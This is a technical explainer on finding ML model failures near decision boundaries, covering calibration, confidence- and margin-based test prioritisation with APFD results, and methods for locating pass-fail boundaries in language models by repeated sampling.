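A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, 80% of the outputs to which it assigns a confidence of 0.8 are correct. A calibrated model's error rate at confidence c is therefore 1 − c.

On a two-class model's learned boundary, both classes have a probability of 0.5, which is the lowest probability the predicted class can have. If the model is calibrated, its error rate is therefore highest on the boundary, at 50%, and falls as confidence rises. With more classes, two that tie for first place can have at most 0.5 each, so a calibrated model's error rate on the boundary is at least 50%.

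This doesn't mean that most errors are near the boundary. Suppose a calibrated model classifies 10,000 inputs, and only 200 of them get a low confidence:

| Group | Inputs | Average confidence | Expected errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near the boundary | 200 | 0.55 | 200 × 0.45 = 90 |
| Everything else | 9,800 | 0.98 | 9,800 × 0.02 = 196 |
| Total | 10,000 | 0.97 | 286 |

A tester who checks the 200 low-confidence inputs finds 90 errors, about 16 times as many as expected in 200 random inputs. Finding 90 errors by random sampling would take about 3,150 inputs. But a tester who checks only the low-confidence inputs misses 196 of the 286 errors, or 69%.

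The share they miss depends on how many inputs lie near the boundary. If 2,000 of the 10,000 inputs had an average confidence of 0.55, they would account for 900 of the 1,060 errors, but checking them would take ten times as long.

Calibration describes an average over a particular set of inputs, so it may not hold for inputs that a search generates. A boundary search on a two-class model will find failures wherever the learned and intended boundaries differ, even if the model is excellent and no user would enter those inputs. Researchers have to test real inputs to learn whether failures concentrate near the boundary in actual use.

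### When confidence is wrong

Suppose the model in the example is overconfident, and only 94% of the outputs with a confidence of 0.98 are correct. The larger group then contains 588 errors instead of 196. Testing the 200 uncertain inputs still finds 90 errors, but this is now only about seven times as many as testing 200 random inputs would find, and it misses 87% of the errors.

This kind of overconfidence doesn't change how the inputs rank by confidence, so testers can still start with the lowest-confidence inputs. A model can also be calibrated without ranking inputs usefully. If it gave every input in the example a confidence of 0.97, its average confidence would match its accuracy, but the tester would have no reason to check one input before another.

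A common measure of the order is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong output has a lower confidence than a randomly chosen correct one. Ties count as half, so a useless order scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. If all the inputs within each group have the same confidence, the original example scores only 0.65, because most of the errors have the same confidence as most of the correct outputs. Yet its first 200 tests find errors 16 times as often as random tests do. A tester who can run only a few hundred tests should therefore look at how many failures the first few hundred contain, as well as the AUROC.

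### Choosing real inputs by confidence or margin

To compare ways of choosing tests, researchers usually take a labelled dataset, hide the labels, put the inputs in order by some score, and see how early the failures appear. Three common scores use only the probabilities that the classifier assigns to the classes:

- Confidence is the highest probability. The tester starts with the lowest confidence.
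- The margin is the highest probability minus the second highest. The tester starts with the smallest margin.
- DeepGini is 1 − Σp², where the sum runs over the probabilities of all the classes. It is larger when the probability is more spread out, and the tester starts with the highest value.

Of the three scores, the margin measures closeness to a boundary most directly. An input with class probabilities of 0.48, 0.46 and 0.06 has a margin of 0.02, while one with 0.40, 0.20, 0.20 and 0.20 has a margin of 0.20. A tester using the margin would check the first input first, but a tester using confidence or DeepGini would start with the second, because its probability is more spread out. With only two classes, all three scores produce the same order, because one probability determines the other.

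Early results supported the idea that failures concentrate near the learned boundary. *Test Selection for Deep Learning Systems* (Ma, Papadakis and colleagues, 2019) found medium to strong correlations between a model's uncertainty and its mistakes on real data. *DeepGini* (Feng, Wan and colleagues, 2019) found that its score exposed failures sooner than coverage-based methods, which favour inputs that activate more of a network's internal units.

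Weiss and Tonella (2022), in *Simple Techniques Work Surprisingly Well for Neural Network Test Prioritization*, repeated the DeepGini comparison with 100 training runs per dataset. They measured the average percentage of faults detected (APFD). If a set of N inputs contains M failures, and the i-th failure appears at position TFᵢ in the order, then

APFD = 1 − (TF₁ + … + TF_M)/(NM) + 1/(2N).

A random order scores about 50%. The best possible score is 100% minus half the failure rate, so it is 90% for a model that fails on 20% of the inputs. The order in the 10,000-input example would score about 65%.

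| Dataset | Confidence: ordinary inputs | Margin: ordinary inputs | Confidence: with corrupted inputs | Margin: with corrupted inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.2 | 98.2 | 88.1 | 88.6 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 86.4 | 86.3 | 72.3 | 71.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 70.8 | 70.6 | 68.8 | 68.5 |
| IMDb film reviews | 73.5 | 73.5 | 68.9 | 68.9 |

DeepGini's score was always within 0.3 points of the score for plain confidence. Most of the coverage methods did little better than a random order. Corruption, such as blur in an image or typing errors in a review, lowered the scores, but confidence and margin both still ranked failures much earlier than a random order would. Part of the drop is unavoidable, because the maximum possible score is lower for a model that fails more often.

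#### Unfamiliar and attacked inputs

A model can also be wrong on an input that is far from every boundary but unlike anything in its training data. *When Ambiguity Meets Atypicality* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces DuFP, a method for finding both kinds of failure. DuFP uses activity in the network's second-to-last layer to compare each input with the training examples, and calculates two numbers. The first is high if a rival class fits the input nearly as well as the predicted class, and the second is high if few training examples of the predicted class lie nearby. DuFP combines the two into one score.

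Li and colleagues compared DuFP with 22 earlier methods on ordinary inputs, corrupted inputs, and an equal mixture of ordinary inputs and inputs altered to fool the model. The table shows the APFD for margin and DuFP.

| Dataset | Margin: ordinary | Margin: corrupted | Margin: attacked | DuFP: ordinary | DuFP: corrupted | DuFP: attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 83.9 | 54.7 | 51.7 | 87.5 | 55.9 | 66.8 |
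| CIFAR-10 | 77.2 | 70.1 | 49.8 | 78.8 | 72.5 | 55.6 |
| SVHN | 88.8 | 87.8 | 50.4 | 90.9 | 90.0 | 65.8 |
| ImageNet-100 | 87.0 | 86.3 | 84.5 | 87.4 | 86.6 | 85.1 |
| AG News | 85.0 | 73.0 | 75.8 | 86.3 | 74.8 | 76.5 |
| DBpedia | 90.8 | 80.5 | 82.7 | 95.6 | 81.8 | 84.7 |

On ordinary inputs, DuFP usually beat margin by only a few points, so closeness to a boundary already captures most of what such scores can detect on these datasets. On three of the attacked image sets, margin did no better than random order, and information about unfamiliar inputs helped much more.

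Weiss and Tonella expected the opposite, and left attacks out of their experiments because they thought attacks would make DeepGini look too good. DeepGini had scored above 98% on attacked digits in its original experiments. The results are compatible if the attacks differed. Some attacks stop as soon as the output changes, which leaves the image just across the boundary with a small margin. Others change the image as much as a fixed limit allows and can push it well past the boundary, where the model is confidently wrong. Li and colleagues mixed five attacks of both types, so this explanation is likely, but neither study tested it.

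#### How many failures, and how many kinds

APFD scores the whole test order, but a tester usually stops early. *Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) counts the failures in the first 50, 100, 150 and 200 tests. Averaged over these four counts and 22 combinations of classifier and dataset, which included digits, film reviews and Android apps, DeepGini found 59 failures in 125 tests, while random selection found about 16.

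Another score, distance-based surprise adequacy (DSA), found 105. DSA is high when the network's internal activity on an input is far from its activity on training examples of the predicted class, relative to the distance between classes. But Weiss and Tonella got a lower APFD from DSA than from confidence on all four datasets, and a version that Li and colleagues tried performed close to random. The studies used different implementations and scored different parts of the order, so it's unclear which result a tester should expect.

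Many failures can have the same cause, so Zhang and colleagues grouped similar failures into clusters. To check whether the failures in a cluster had a common cause, they retrained models on most of one cluster. For film reviews, this raised accuracy on the rest of that cluster by an average of 79 percentage points, compared with 16 points on other clusters.

With the simplest film review model, DeepGini found 68.5 failures on average, but in only 2 clusters. Random choice found 21 failures in 4 clusters, and a method that combines uncertain inputs with randomly chosen unfamiliar ones found 34.5 failures in 7.5 clusters. Across all 22 combinations, DeepGini found more clusters on average than random choice (6.9 against 2.7), so the film review result was an unfavourable case for it. But that result shows that a search near one boundary can return the same mistake dozens of times.

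#### Models that classify code

In *Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks*, Asgari, Olsthoorn and Panichella (2026) checked whether results from image classifiers hold for 17 language models adapted to classify source code. The tasks were to detect whether two pieces of code do the same thing, whether code has a security flaw, and whether it shows signs of technical debt, meaning shortcuts that will make it harder to maintain.

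The table gives the median number of failures in 200 tests. For the last two columns, the researchers drew inputs at random but gave uncertain inputs a higher chance of selection.

| Task | Random choice | Weighted by low confidence | Weighted by small margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching code | 41 | 83 | 92 |
| Technical debt | 80 | 102 | 102 |
| Security flaws | 77 | 92 | 94 |

The improvement was about 2.2 times for matching code but only 1.2 to 1.3 times for the other tasks. Boundary tests save the most work on models that rarely fail, and the models for technical debt and security flaws already failed on about 40% of random inputs. Even a perfect method would have found only about 2.5 times as many failures on those two tasks, far short of 16 times.

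#### Estimating how reliable the model is

A model's accuracy on inputs near a boundary is a poor estimate of its overall accuracy. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, accuracy on randomly chosen inputs differed from the true accuracy by an average of 2 percentage points. For inputs chosen by DeepGini, the difference was 36 points.

A tester can correct for this by sampling both groups. In the 10,000-input example, the tester could check all 200 uncertain inputs and a random 200 of the other 9,800. The first group contains 90 errors, and the second sample should contain about 4. Each input in that sample represents 49 inputs, so the estimate is 90 + 4 × 49 = 286 errors, or 2.86%. This estimate is rough, since it would fall to 1.9% if the sample happened to contain only 2 errors.

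Asgari and colleagues found a similar trade-off. On matching code, the margin-weighted method that found the most failures misestimated accuracy by about 11 percentage points, even after a correction for how it chose the inputs. Random selection was off by 2.5 points. A method that divided the inputs into groups by risk and sampled from each group was off by about 2 points, but it found hardly any more failures than random selection.

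### Language models that write answers

A language model assigns a probability to each fragment of text, not to whether the whole answer is correct. These probabilities may be low only because there are several good ways to phrase the answer, and a fluent answer with one wrong idea may still have high probabilities.

Rathnasuriya and Yang (2026), in *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation*, describe a program that should compare every pair of numbers in a list but compares only neighbours. The model was about as confident in it as in a correct program. They tested four small open models on standard programming tasks and tried 17 uncertainty measures based on the generated programs. For each combination of model and test set, the best AUROC was between 0.60 and 0.70. No measure was best for every combination, and the most useful measure for one model could be close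 to chance for another.

In a harder set of tasks, confidence was sometimes higher for failures than for successes. CodeLlama's average confidence was 0.956 on programs that failed and 0.943 on programs that worked. Only 6.5% of its programs worked, and none of those were in the quarter with the highest confidence. A tester who started with the lowest-confidence programs would have found failures more slowly than by choosing at random.

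Recalibration doesn't solve this problem. Rathnasuriya and Yang adjusted CodeLlama's confidence on a set of introductory tasks to match how often its programs worked. The average squared difference between the predicted probability and the result, known as the Brier score, fell from 0.459 to 0.248. But CodeLlama solved 46% of those tasks, and predicting 0.46 for every program would also score 0.46 × 0.54 = 0.248. The adjusted confidence matched the success rate better on average but was almost useless for deciding which program to check.

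Asking a stronger model to state its confidence can work somewhat better. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to choose open geometry conjectures that it had at least an even chance of settling, and to estimate the chance for each. The model then attempted 87 of them. Its forecasts had an AUROC of 0.714, even though the selection had already excluded the problems it considered least promising.

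The reliability of stated confidence varies a lot between models. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested 15 leading models on 200 questions. Two had better Brier scores than a human tester, but several did worse than a random baseline. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and newer models were not always better calibrated than older ones. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026), stated confidence did not reliably separate correct answers from invented ones across several model families.

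When a model isn't asked for a number, the wording of its answer is even less useful for finding errors. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found that answers containing a hedge were wrong 64% of the time, compared with 40% for the others. Checking hedged answers first would therefore find errors more often, but 75% of the wrong answers contained no hedge, and hedging predicted errors with an AUROC of only 0.56.

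These results make it hard to treat a language model's low confidence as closeness to a boundary. A classifier's boundary is where two classes tie. When a language model writes an answer, many different texts can be correct, so a drop in the probability of one fragment does not necessarily mean that the model is close to giving a wrong answer.

### Confident errors and omitted boundaries

Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost (2015) separated errors into "known unknowns", where the model is uncertain, and "unknown unknowns", where it is confident but wrong. *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (2016) gives the example of a classifier trained on black dogs and white cats, which may label a white dog as a cat with near certainty. The photograph can be far from the learned boundary because the classifier has learned to separate colours instead of animals.

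An omitted boundary leads to the same kind of error. A simple version of the lending model approves an applicant when z = 0.04 × score − 24.46 is positive. The formula 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) is a standard way to turn z into a probability of approval. The correct policy still approves scores from 600 up, except for the fraud band from 750 to 760.

| Score | Correct decision | Model's decision | Model's confidence |
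|---|---|---|---|
| 611 | approve | refuse | 0.505 |
| 600 | approve | refuse | 0.613 |
| 750 | refuse | approve | 0.996 |
| 760 | refuse | approve | 0.997 |

Suppose a tester tries every score in order of the model's confidence, lowest first. The first 24 tests cover scores from 600 to 623 and find all 12 failures from the misplaced boundary. The tester must then try 252 more scores before reaching the fraud band at 750. Random testing would reach the band after an average of 46 tests. The best order for finding a misplaced boundary is therefore much worse than random testing for finding an omitted one.

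Confident errors are common in language models too. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) describes models that gave wrong answers with high certainty to questions they could answer correctly. In its examples, the wrong answer had a high probability, and repeated samples had much the same meaning. In *HACK* (2025), between 9% and 43% of the wrong answers to such questions came with high certainty, depending on the model, the prompt and how certainty was measured. Those models are now old, but the 2026 results on unhedged answers and confident code show that the problem persists.

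A tester needs something other than the model's confidence to find such errors. *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* proposes using an oracle's answers to guide the search, so that after finding one confident error, the tester looks for similar inputs. The tester can find the first error by checking a random sample of confident outputs. In the 10,000-input example, though, a sample of 200 would contain about four errors, so finding each one takes about 50 checks, compared with about two near the boundary.

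### Why almost every image is near a boundary

The measures of closeness so far have used the model's probabilities. A tester could instead measure how much an input has to change before the output does. For images, this distance is a poor way to single out risky inputs, and *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) explains why with a simple model.

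Suppose a classifier has a flat boundary and gets a particular photograph right. The tester adds Gaussian noise, which changes each of the photograph's n values by a random amount with standard deviation s, and the classifier misclassifies 1% of the noisy copies. The distance to the boundary follows in three steps:

1. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary can carry the image across it. The rest moves the image parallel to the boundary.
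2. The part that points at the boundary is a single random number with standard deviation s, however many pixels the image has.
3. Such a number exceeds 2.33s in 1% of cases, so the boundary must be 2.33s away.

If the share of misclassified copies is μ, the distance to the boundary is −sΦ⁻¹(μ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For a given μ, this distance doesn't depend on the number of dimensions, n, but the typical length of the noise is s√n, or about 55s for the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 photograph. If 99% of the noisy copies stay on the correct side, the boundary is about 2.3s away, which is about 24 times closer than a typical copy. With only three values per input, the typical length of the noise would be 1.7s, which is less than the distance to the boundary.

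Ford and colleagues found that most of the networks they tested came close to the formula's prediction, even though neural networks don't have flat boundaries. For one photograph of a panda, the formula predicted a distance of 0.246 to the boundary with a particular wrong class, and a search found that boundary at 0.189. The noise in that test typically had a length of 31.4. The formula was least accurate for a network trained to resist small changes, whose boundaries were further away than predicted.

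Ford and colleagues use a theorem about Gaussian noise to show that if a model gets 1% of the noisy copies of an input wrong, at least half of all the copies lie within 2.33s of an error, where s is the standard deviation of the noise. This is true for a boundary of any shape, curved or flat, provided that the noise doesn't change the correct label.

In the simple lending model, only 24 of the 551 possible scores lie within 12 points of the threshold, so a tester who concentrates on them can set aside 96% of the inputs. But almost every photograph has a boundary very close to it in some direction, so closeness to a boundary gives a tester little reason to check one photograph before another.

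The margin remains useful because it measures the model's confidence rather than the distance to a boundary in pixels. A model can give a photograph a confidence of 0.99 even though a tiny, carefully chosen change would reverse the output. That photograph is close to a boundary in pixels, but its margin is large, so a tester ranking by margin would check it late. For real photographs, ranking by margin is therefore better supported than searching for the smallest pixel change. Distance is more informative when the search can vary only a few features, as in DeepJanus, because there are far fewer directions in which a boundary could be close.

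## Locating boundaries in language models by repeated sampling

A language model's confidence is a poor predictor of where it fails, so a tester has to run the model and judge its answers. Search methods that work on classifiers must be adapted for language models because there is no obvious midpoint between two prompts, one word can reverse the correct answer, and the same prompt can pass on one run and fail on the next.

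Even the learned boundary is hard to define. *Decision Potential Surface* (2025) treats every possible answer as a separate class. A model that chooses from 100,000 text fragments has 10⁵⁰ possible ten-fragment answers, too many for anyone to map the boundaries between them. Testers avoid this problem by sorting answers into acceptable and unacceptable. They then look for the pass-fail boundary, which requires an oracle.

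### Pass probability and sampling error

The pass probability p of a prompt is the chance that the model answers it acceptably on a single sample. The boundary consists of the prompts for which p is near 0.5. A tester estimates p by running the prompt n times and dividing the number of passes by n. The standard error of this estimate is √(p(1 − p)/n), which is largest when p is 0.5.

| Samples | Standard error at p = 0.5 | Where about 95% of estimates fall |
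|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.158 | 0.19 to 0.81 |
| 40 | 0.079 | 0.35 to 0.65 |
| 160 | 0.040 | 0.42 to 0.58 |

Halving the error in an estimated pass probability takes four times as many samples. Small samples are especially misleading in a search, because the search also keeps prompts that look close to the boundary only by chance. Suppose a tester tries 1,000 prompts with a pass probability of 0.8 and 50 with a pass probability of 0.5, and keeps those that pass 40% to 60% of the time. With ten samples per prompt, the tester keeps about 120 of the first group and 33 of the second, so most of the kept prompts are far from the boundary. With 40 samples per prompt, the tester keeps about 3 of the first group and 42 of the second. Retesting the kept prompts with fresh samples identifies most of the mistakes.

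The choice of 0.5 is a convention. A shop that needs its refund assistant to be right 99% of the time cares about prompts that pass 95% of the time, which are far from the boundary by this definition. Confirming such a high rate takes hundreds of runs, so starting with 0.5 takes far fewer.

Many prompts give mixed results. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), an agent based on Claude Sonnet attempted 87 tasks five times each. It passed 24 at least once, but only 12 every time. *AgentLens* (2026) ran a coding agent based on GLM-5.1 five times on 32 test scenarios. The agent always passed 15, always failed one, and gave mixed results on the other 16. Its overall quality score hardly changed between runs, with a mean of 67.28 out of 100 and a standard deviation of 0.94, so a tester looking only at that score would have missed the instability.

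Shorter tasks can be more stable. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) ran 200 tests five times each. Each test checked whether a model's judgment of an answer agreed with the answer it had generated. On average, 92% of a test's runs gave its most common result. The figure was 96% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 95% for GPT-5.2. Five runs can still miss occasional failures, because a prompt that passes with probability 0.9 will pass all five 59% of the time.

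### Dynamic Boundary Evaluation

To search for prompts with a pass probability near 0.5, a tester needs a way to make a prompt slightly easier or harder. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (Wang, Yu and Zhang, 2026) does this by combining a plain request with up to three additions that make it harder. Its method, Dynamic Boundary Evaluation, also puts prompts and models on a common scale, so a tester can compare models with different boundaries.

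| Category | Plain requests | Possible additions | Example of an addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 823 | 83 | a limit on the length of the answer |
| Over-refusal | 1,500 | 52 | harmless wording that resembles a dangerous request |
| Sycophancy | 1,080 | 47 | an appeal to authority in support of a false claim |
| Refusal of harmful requests | 875 | 397 | – |

In the instruction-following tests, the model has to complete a writing task while obeying every added rule. The requests in the over-refusal tests come mainly from XSTest and OR-Bench, and the model passes if it helps. In the sycophancy tests, a user insists on a wrong answer to a factual question, sometimes over several messages, and the model passes if it doesn't give in.

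A program checks the instruction-following answers, and a language model judges the rest. The definition of a pass partly determines where the boundary lies. In the sycophancy tests, the judge accepts a clarifying question such as "What source?" but fails an answer that presents both views as plausible. A judge that always required the correct answer would find lower pass probabilities for the same model.

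#### The difficulty scale

The scale comes from the Rasch model, a formula from educational testing. It gives each model an ability θ and each prompt a difficulty β, and predicts

p = 1/(1 + e^−(θ − β)).

The pass probability depends only on the difference between ability and difficulty. It is 0.5 when they are equal, 0.73 when ability is higher by 1, and 0.27 when ability is lower by 1. For a pass probability of 0.99, ability must be higher by about 4.6.

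To set the scale, Wang and colleagues used nine open models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. For each category, they built 500 prompts from random combinations of requests and additions. They planned 40 samples per prompt from every model, or 180,000 runs per category. They stopped early on uninformative prompts, those on which each model had either passed or failed all of its first 14 samples, and this saved an average of 15% of the runs. A model with a true pass probability of 0.2 fails 14 times in a row only 4.4% of the time, so this rule seldom discards a useful prompt.

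They then kept the prompts that at least one model passed between 20% and 80% of the time, which left 183 to 416 per category. Finally, they chose the abilities and difficulties that best explained all the results, with the average ability set to zero.

#### The search

The search looks for prompts near one target model's boundary. It needs only the model's answers, and repeats these steps:

1. It picks a plain request, favouring requests that have already led to prompts near the boundary but still trying others.
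2. It picks a number of additions from zero to three, then picks additions that are compatible with each other, and combines them with the request. A fixed template does this for instruction following, and a language model does it for the other categories.
3. It runs the prompt 14 times. If the pass rate falls outside a wide band, usually 0.3 to 0.7, the prompt earns no reward. Otherwise, the search runs it another 26 times.
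4. It calculates the reward, 1 − 2|p − 0.5|, from the measured pass rate. A prompt that passes 20 times out of 40 earns 1, and one that passes 28 times earns 0.6.
5. It uses the result to guide later choices. If the prompt was much too easy, the search becomes more likely to use one more addition, and if it was much too hard, one fewer.

The search keeps each prompt whose pass rate falls within a narrower band, usually 0.4 to 0.6. It stops after finding 50 such prompts, after 1,000 rounds, or after 200 rounds without finding a new one.

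#### How close the prompts were to the boundary

Wang and colleagues ran the search on each of the nine models, then tested the resulting prompts on all nine to calculate each prompt's difficulty. If the search works, it should find harder prompts for more capable models. The rank correlation between a model's ability and the average difficulty of its prompts was 0.90 for refusing harmful requests, 0.92 for over-refusal, and 0.97 for both instruction following and sycophancy.

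The Rasch formula should also predict that each model passes its own prompts about half the time. The average predicted pass probability was between 0.4 and 0.6 for 29 of the 36 combinations of model and category. The lowest average was 0.352, for Qwen2.5-72B on instruction following, and the highest was 0.830, for a small DeepSeek model on refusing harmful requests. The DeepSeek model's prompts in that category were probably much too easy, or the formula fitted the model badly.

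Predictions for individual prompts were less accurate than the averages. They typically differed from the measured pass rates by 0.14 to 0.34, well above the 0.079 expected from sampling alone. A single ability score can't represent, for example, a model that obeys length limits but ignores format rules.

The search chose each prompt because the target passed it about half the time, and those same results then helped to set the prompt's difficulty. To remove this circularity, Wang and colleagues repeated the calculation without the target's results on its own prompts. The correlations were still 0.82 to 0.97, and the average prediction in each category was between 0.46 and 0.60. The search finds prompts of roughly the right difficulty, but an individual prompt may not be exactly on the boundary.

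#### Testing a model outside the original nine

The method places a new model on the scale by running it on existing prompts, each chosen to match the current estimate of the model's ability. If the estimate falls clearly outside the range of the nine reference models, the method searches for new prompts and runs the reference models on them to find how difficult each prompt is. Finding the difficulties of 50 new prompts takes 50 × 9 × 40 = 18,000 runs.

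Wang and colleagues tried this with five models from other families. Across the four categories, seven of the 20 abilities fell outside the reference range. The shorter test didn't always detect this. On sycophancy, it estimated Phi-4-reasoning-plus's ability at 1.78, inside the reference range, while the full set of prompts gave 3.13, well above the range.

The nine reference models are much weaker than the leading models of late 2026. All nine may fail a prompt that a leading model passes half the time, and their failures would show only that the prompt is hard. This rarely happened with the five models tested, for which the researchers dropped at most 3 of about 50 new prompts. A tester who wants the boundary of just one model can use the search without the scale.

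#### Consistent failure earns no reward

A prompt the model always fails scores 1 − 2|0 − 0.5| = 0, the same as one it always passes. The search therefore finds unreliable behaviour but misses consistent failure.

Suppose a refund assistant wrongly refunds every old purchase that a customer describes as a gift, so its pass probability on those requests is 0. The search then uses fewer additions and less often chooses the requests that produced these failures, which moves it away from the most serious fault. Repeated runs don't reveal the fault either, because the assistant behaves the same way every time. *Comparing Large Language Models on Scrum Certification-Style Questions* (2026) found very little variation over five runs, and warns against mistaking low variation for correctness.

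The remedy takes little extra work, since the search has already run these prompts. After 14 failures in a row, a tester can be 95% confident that the pass probability is below 0.19. The tester should save every such prompt and check it by hand, in case the judge was wrong.

### Knowledge Boundary Discovery

Judging every answer takes a lot of work, so some researchers search for changes in the model's uncertainty instead. In *Knowledge Boundary Discovery for Large Language Models*, Wang and Lu (2026) try to separate questions a model can answer confidently from those it can't. GLM-4-9B writes the questions, and a smaller target model answers them. The targets were ChatGLM2-6B, ChatGLM3-6B and a 7-billion-parameter Llama chat model, all several years older than current models.

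The method measures uncertainty by entropy, −Σ P(w) log P(w), where P(w) is the probability that the next word is w. Entropy is low when one word has nearly all the probability and high when many words are plausible. The question writer learns by trial and error. After each answer, it receives a reward equal to the change in entropy since the previous answer, |E_previous − E_current|. It usually picks the question with the highest expected reward, but sometimes picks one at random to explore. A round of questions ends when the entropy falls below a threshold.

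Wang and Lu classify an answer with an entropy of 40 or less as within the model's knowledge, and one with 170 or more as beyond it. Of more than 2,000 answers, only about 20% fell in between. The answer to "What treaty ended the Russo-Persian War?" had an entropy of 26.6, and the answer to "Are there limits to human creativity?" had an entropy of 211.3.

Both examples show why entropy can't replace an oracle. The question about creativity has many reasonable answers, so high entropy doesn't mean the model lacks knowledge. Russia and Persia fought several wars, which ended in different treaties, so the question about them was ambiguous even though the model's answers had low entropy.

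The length of the answer probably matters too. With 100,000 possible words, the entropy of a single word can't exceed about 17 bits, so values such as 170 must be sums over many words. A long answer can therefore score higher than a short one even if the average entropy per word is the same.

Entropy separated answerable from unanswerable questions better than seven other measures of confidence on three sets of questions written by people. Its average accuracy over both kinds of question was 67% to 70%, compared with 62% to 63% for the best alternative on each set. The generated questions gave results similar to those from one of the human-written sets. These tests support using entropy as a rough sign that a question may have no definite answer, but they don't show that the generated questions lie near a boundary.

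The question writer's pairs may not be boundary pairs, because its reward, unlike a program derivative, ignores how different the two questions are. It can get a high reward by moving from an easy question about a treaty to an unanswerable one about the cosmos. The questions in a boundary pair must be similar, so to find one, a tester would need a reward that penalises the distance between them.

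### Boundaries set by examples in the prompt

A language model can also learn a classification task from labelled examples in its prompt, without further training, which is called in-context learning. If each example is a pair of numbers, a tester can map the model's boundary as they would for a classifier on tabular data.

Zhao, Nguyen and Grover (2024), in *Probing the Decision Boundaries of In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, mapped the decision boundaries of six language models, including GPT-4o. They gave each model 128 labelled points that a straight line could separate, then asked it to classify every point on a 50 × 50 grid, which took 2,500 queries per map. All six models produced fragmented regions, with patches of one class inside the other, whereas ordinary classifiers trained on the same kind of task produced smooth boundaries.

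Adding examples made the models more accurate but didn't remove the fragments. Shuffling 32 examples or renaming the classes moved the boundary. Storing a model's weights with 4 bits instead of 8 changed its answers mainly where the two classes were almost equally likely. A tester should therefore use the same example order and the same compressed model that users will get.

If a region is fragmented, bisection would find the edge of one patch and miss the rest. These models are old, and current ones may produce different maps. Thavarasa and Sukumar found that small models apply a stated rule such as "greater than 5" quite reliably, so a tester who can state the rule should put it in the prompt instead of relying on examples alone.

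*The Alchemy of Thought* (2026) compared three language models with simple classifiers on real text, giving both the same ten examples for each prediction. The models and the classifiers agreed more often when the examples were relevant to the text being classified.

### Small changes to the wording

Rewording a prompt can move it across the boundary even when the correct answer stays the same. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) measured this on six multiple-choice tests. It made several kinds of change within each of four groups and recorded the largest drop in accuracy. The table gives the average drop in percentage points.

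| Model | Typos, spacing and other word changes | Extra characters around the prompt | Added context | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion parameters | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Nearly all of the changes kept the information needed to answer. Larger models handled stray characters better but were still sensitive to typos. Step-by-step reasoning made Claude Opus 4.5 more accurate, but only reduced its average accuracy drop under three kinds of word change from 2.8 to 2.4 points.

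Romanou and colleagues also split the variation in each model's results into two parts. One part comes from questions that are consistently easy or hard, and the other from questions that the model gets right with some wordings and wrong with others. The second part was more than a quarter of the total for the commercial models and about half for most of the open ones. They ran each prompt only once, so the second part includes any random variation between runs. They also recorded the largest drop in each group, which makes the effect look bigger than it is on average.

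Some apparent sensitivity to the prompt comes from the grading. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, gave seven models the same questions in 12 prompt templates. With a rigid scoring method, Gemma 2's accuracy on one science test ranged from 25% to 90%. When a language model judged whether each answer had the right meaning, the standard deviation of that accuracy across templates fell from 28 percentage points to 0.5. A tester who sees a large drop can check for this by first reading some of the answers marked wrong.

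Human graders confirmed that most of the answers were stable. On 73% of the questions they checked, the answers to all 12 templates were either all right or all wrong, but on the other 27%, at least one template changed the result. An average can stay almost constant while some answers change from right to wrong and others from wrong to right, so a boundary tester needs the results for each question.

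Other recent evidence is also mixed. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) reworded 262 prompts about which of two things to protect and sampled each version four times. It found no statistically reliable shift in the overall behaviour of four models. *Beyond Prompt Engineering* (2026) analysed 132,000 prompt variations and found that prompts with better average results were also more stable. This is partly because a prompt that passes 95% of the time has little room to vary. Prompts that pass about 50% of the time have the most room, so testers should expect rewording to matter most for them.

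### A procedure for testers

Suppose a shop uses a language model to write product descriptions and has 16 house rules, such as "use at most 60 words" and "mention the price once". The shop wants to know how many rules the model can follow at once.

**1. The tester chooses the quantity to vary.** Its values must have an order, so that the tester can tell which prompt lies between two others. Here the quantity is the number of rules. The tester puts the rules in a fixed order, so that each prompt contains all the rules in the previous prompt plus one more.

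**2. Defining a pass before running anything.** A description passes if it follows every rule in the prompt. The shop chose rules that a program can check, so mistakes in judging won't make the boundary harder to locate.

**3. Sample and narrow.** The tester takes ten samples at each step and bisects, treating five or more passes as "above the boundary". With no rules, there is nothing to break, so the tester can skip that end of the range. The results might be:

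| Number of rules | Passes out of 10 | Range that remains |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0 | 0–16 |
| 8 | 9 | 8–16 |
| 12 | 1 | 8–12 |
| 10 | 3 | 8–10 |
| 9 | 6 | 9–10 |

**4. Confirm with fresh samples.** With only ten samples, the search can move in the wrong direction. If the true pass probability at nine rules is 0.625, the model has a 13% chance of passing fewer than five of the ten. The tester therefore takes 40 new samples at each of 8, 9, 10 and 11 rules. If the model passes 34, 25, 15 and 7 times, the pass probability falls steadily and crosses 0.5 around nine or ten rules. Forty samples at each number of rules are not enough to locate the crossing more exactly.

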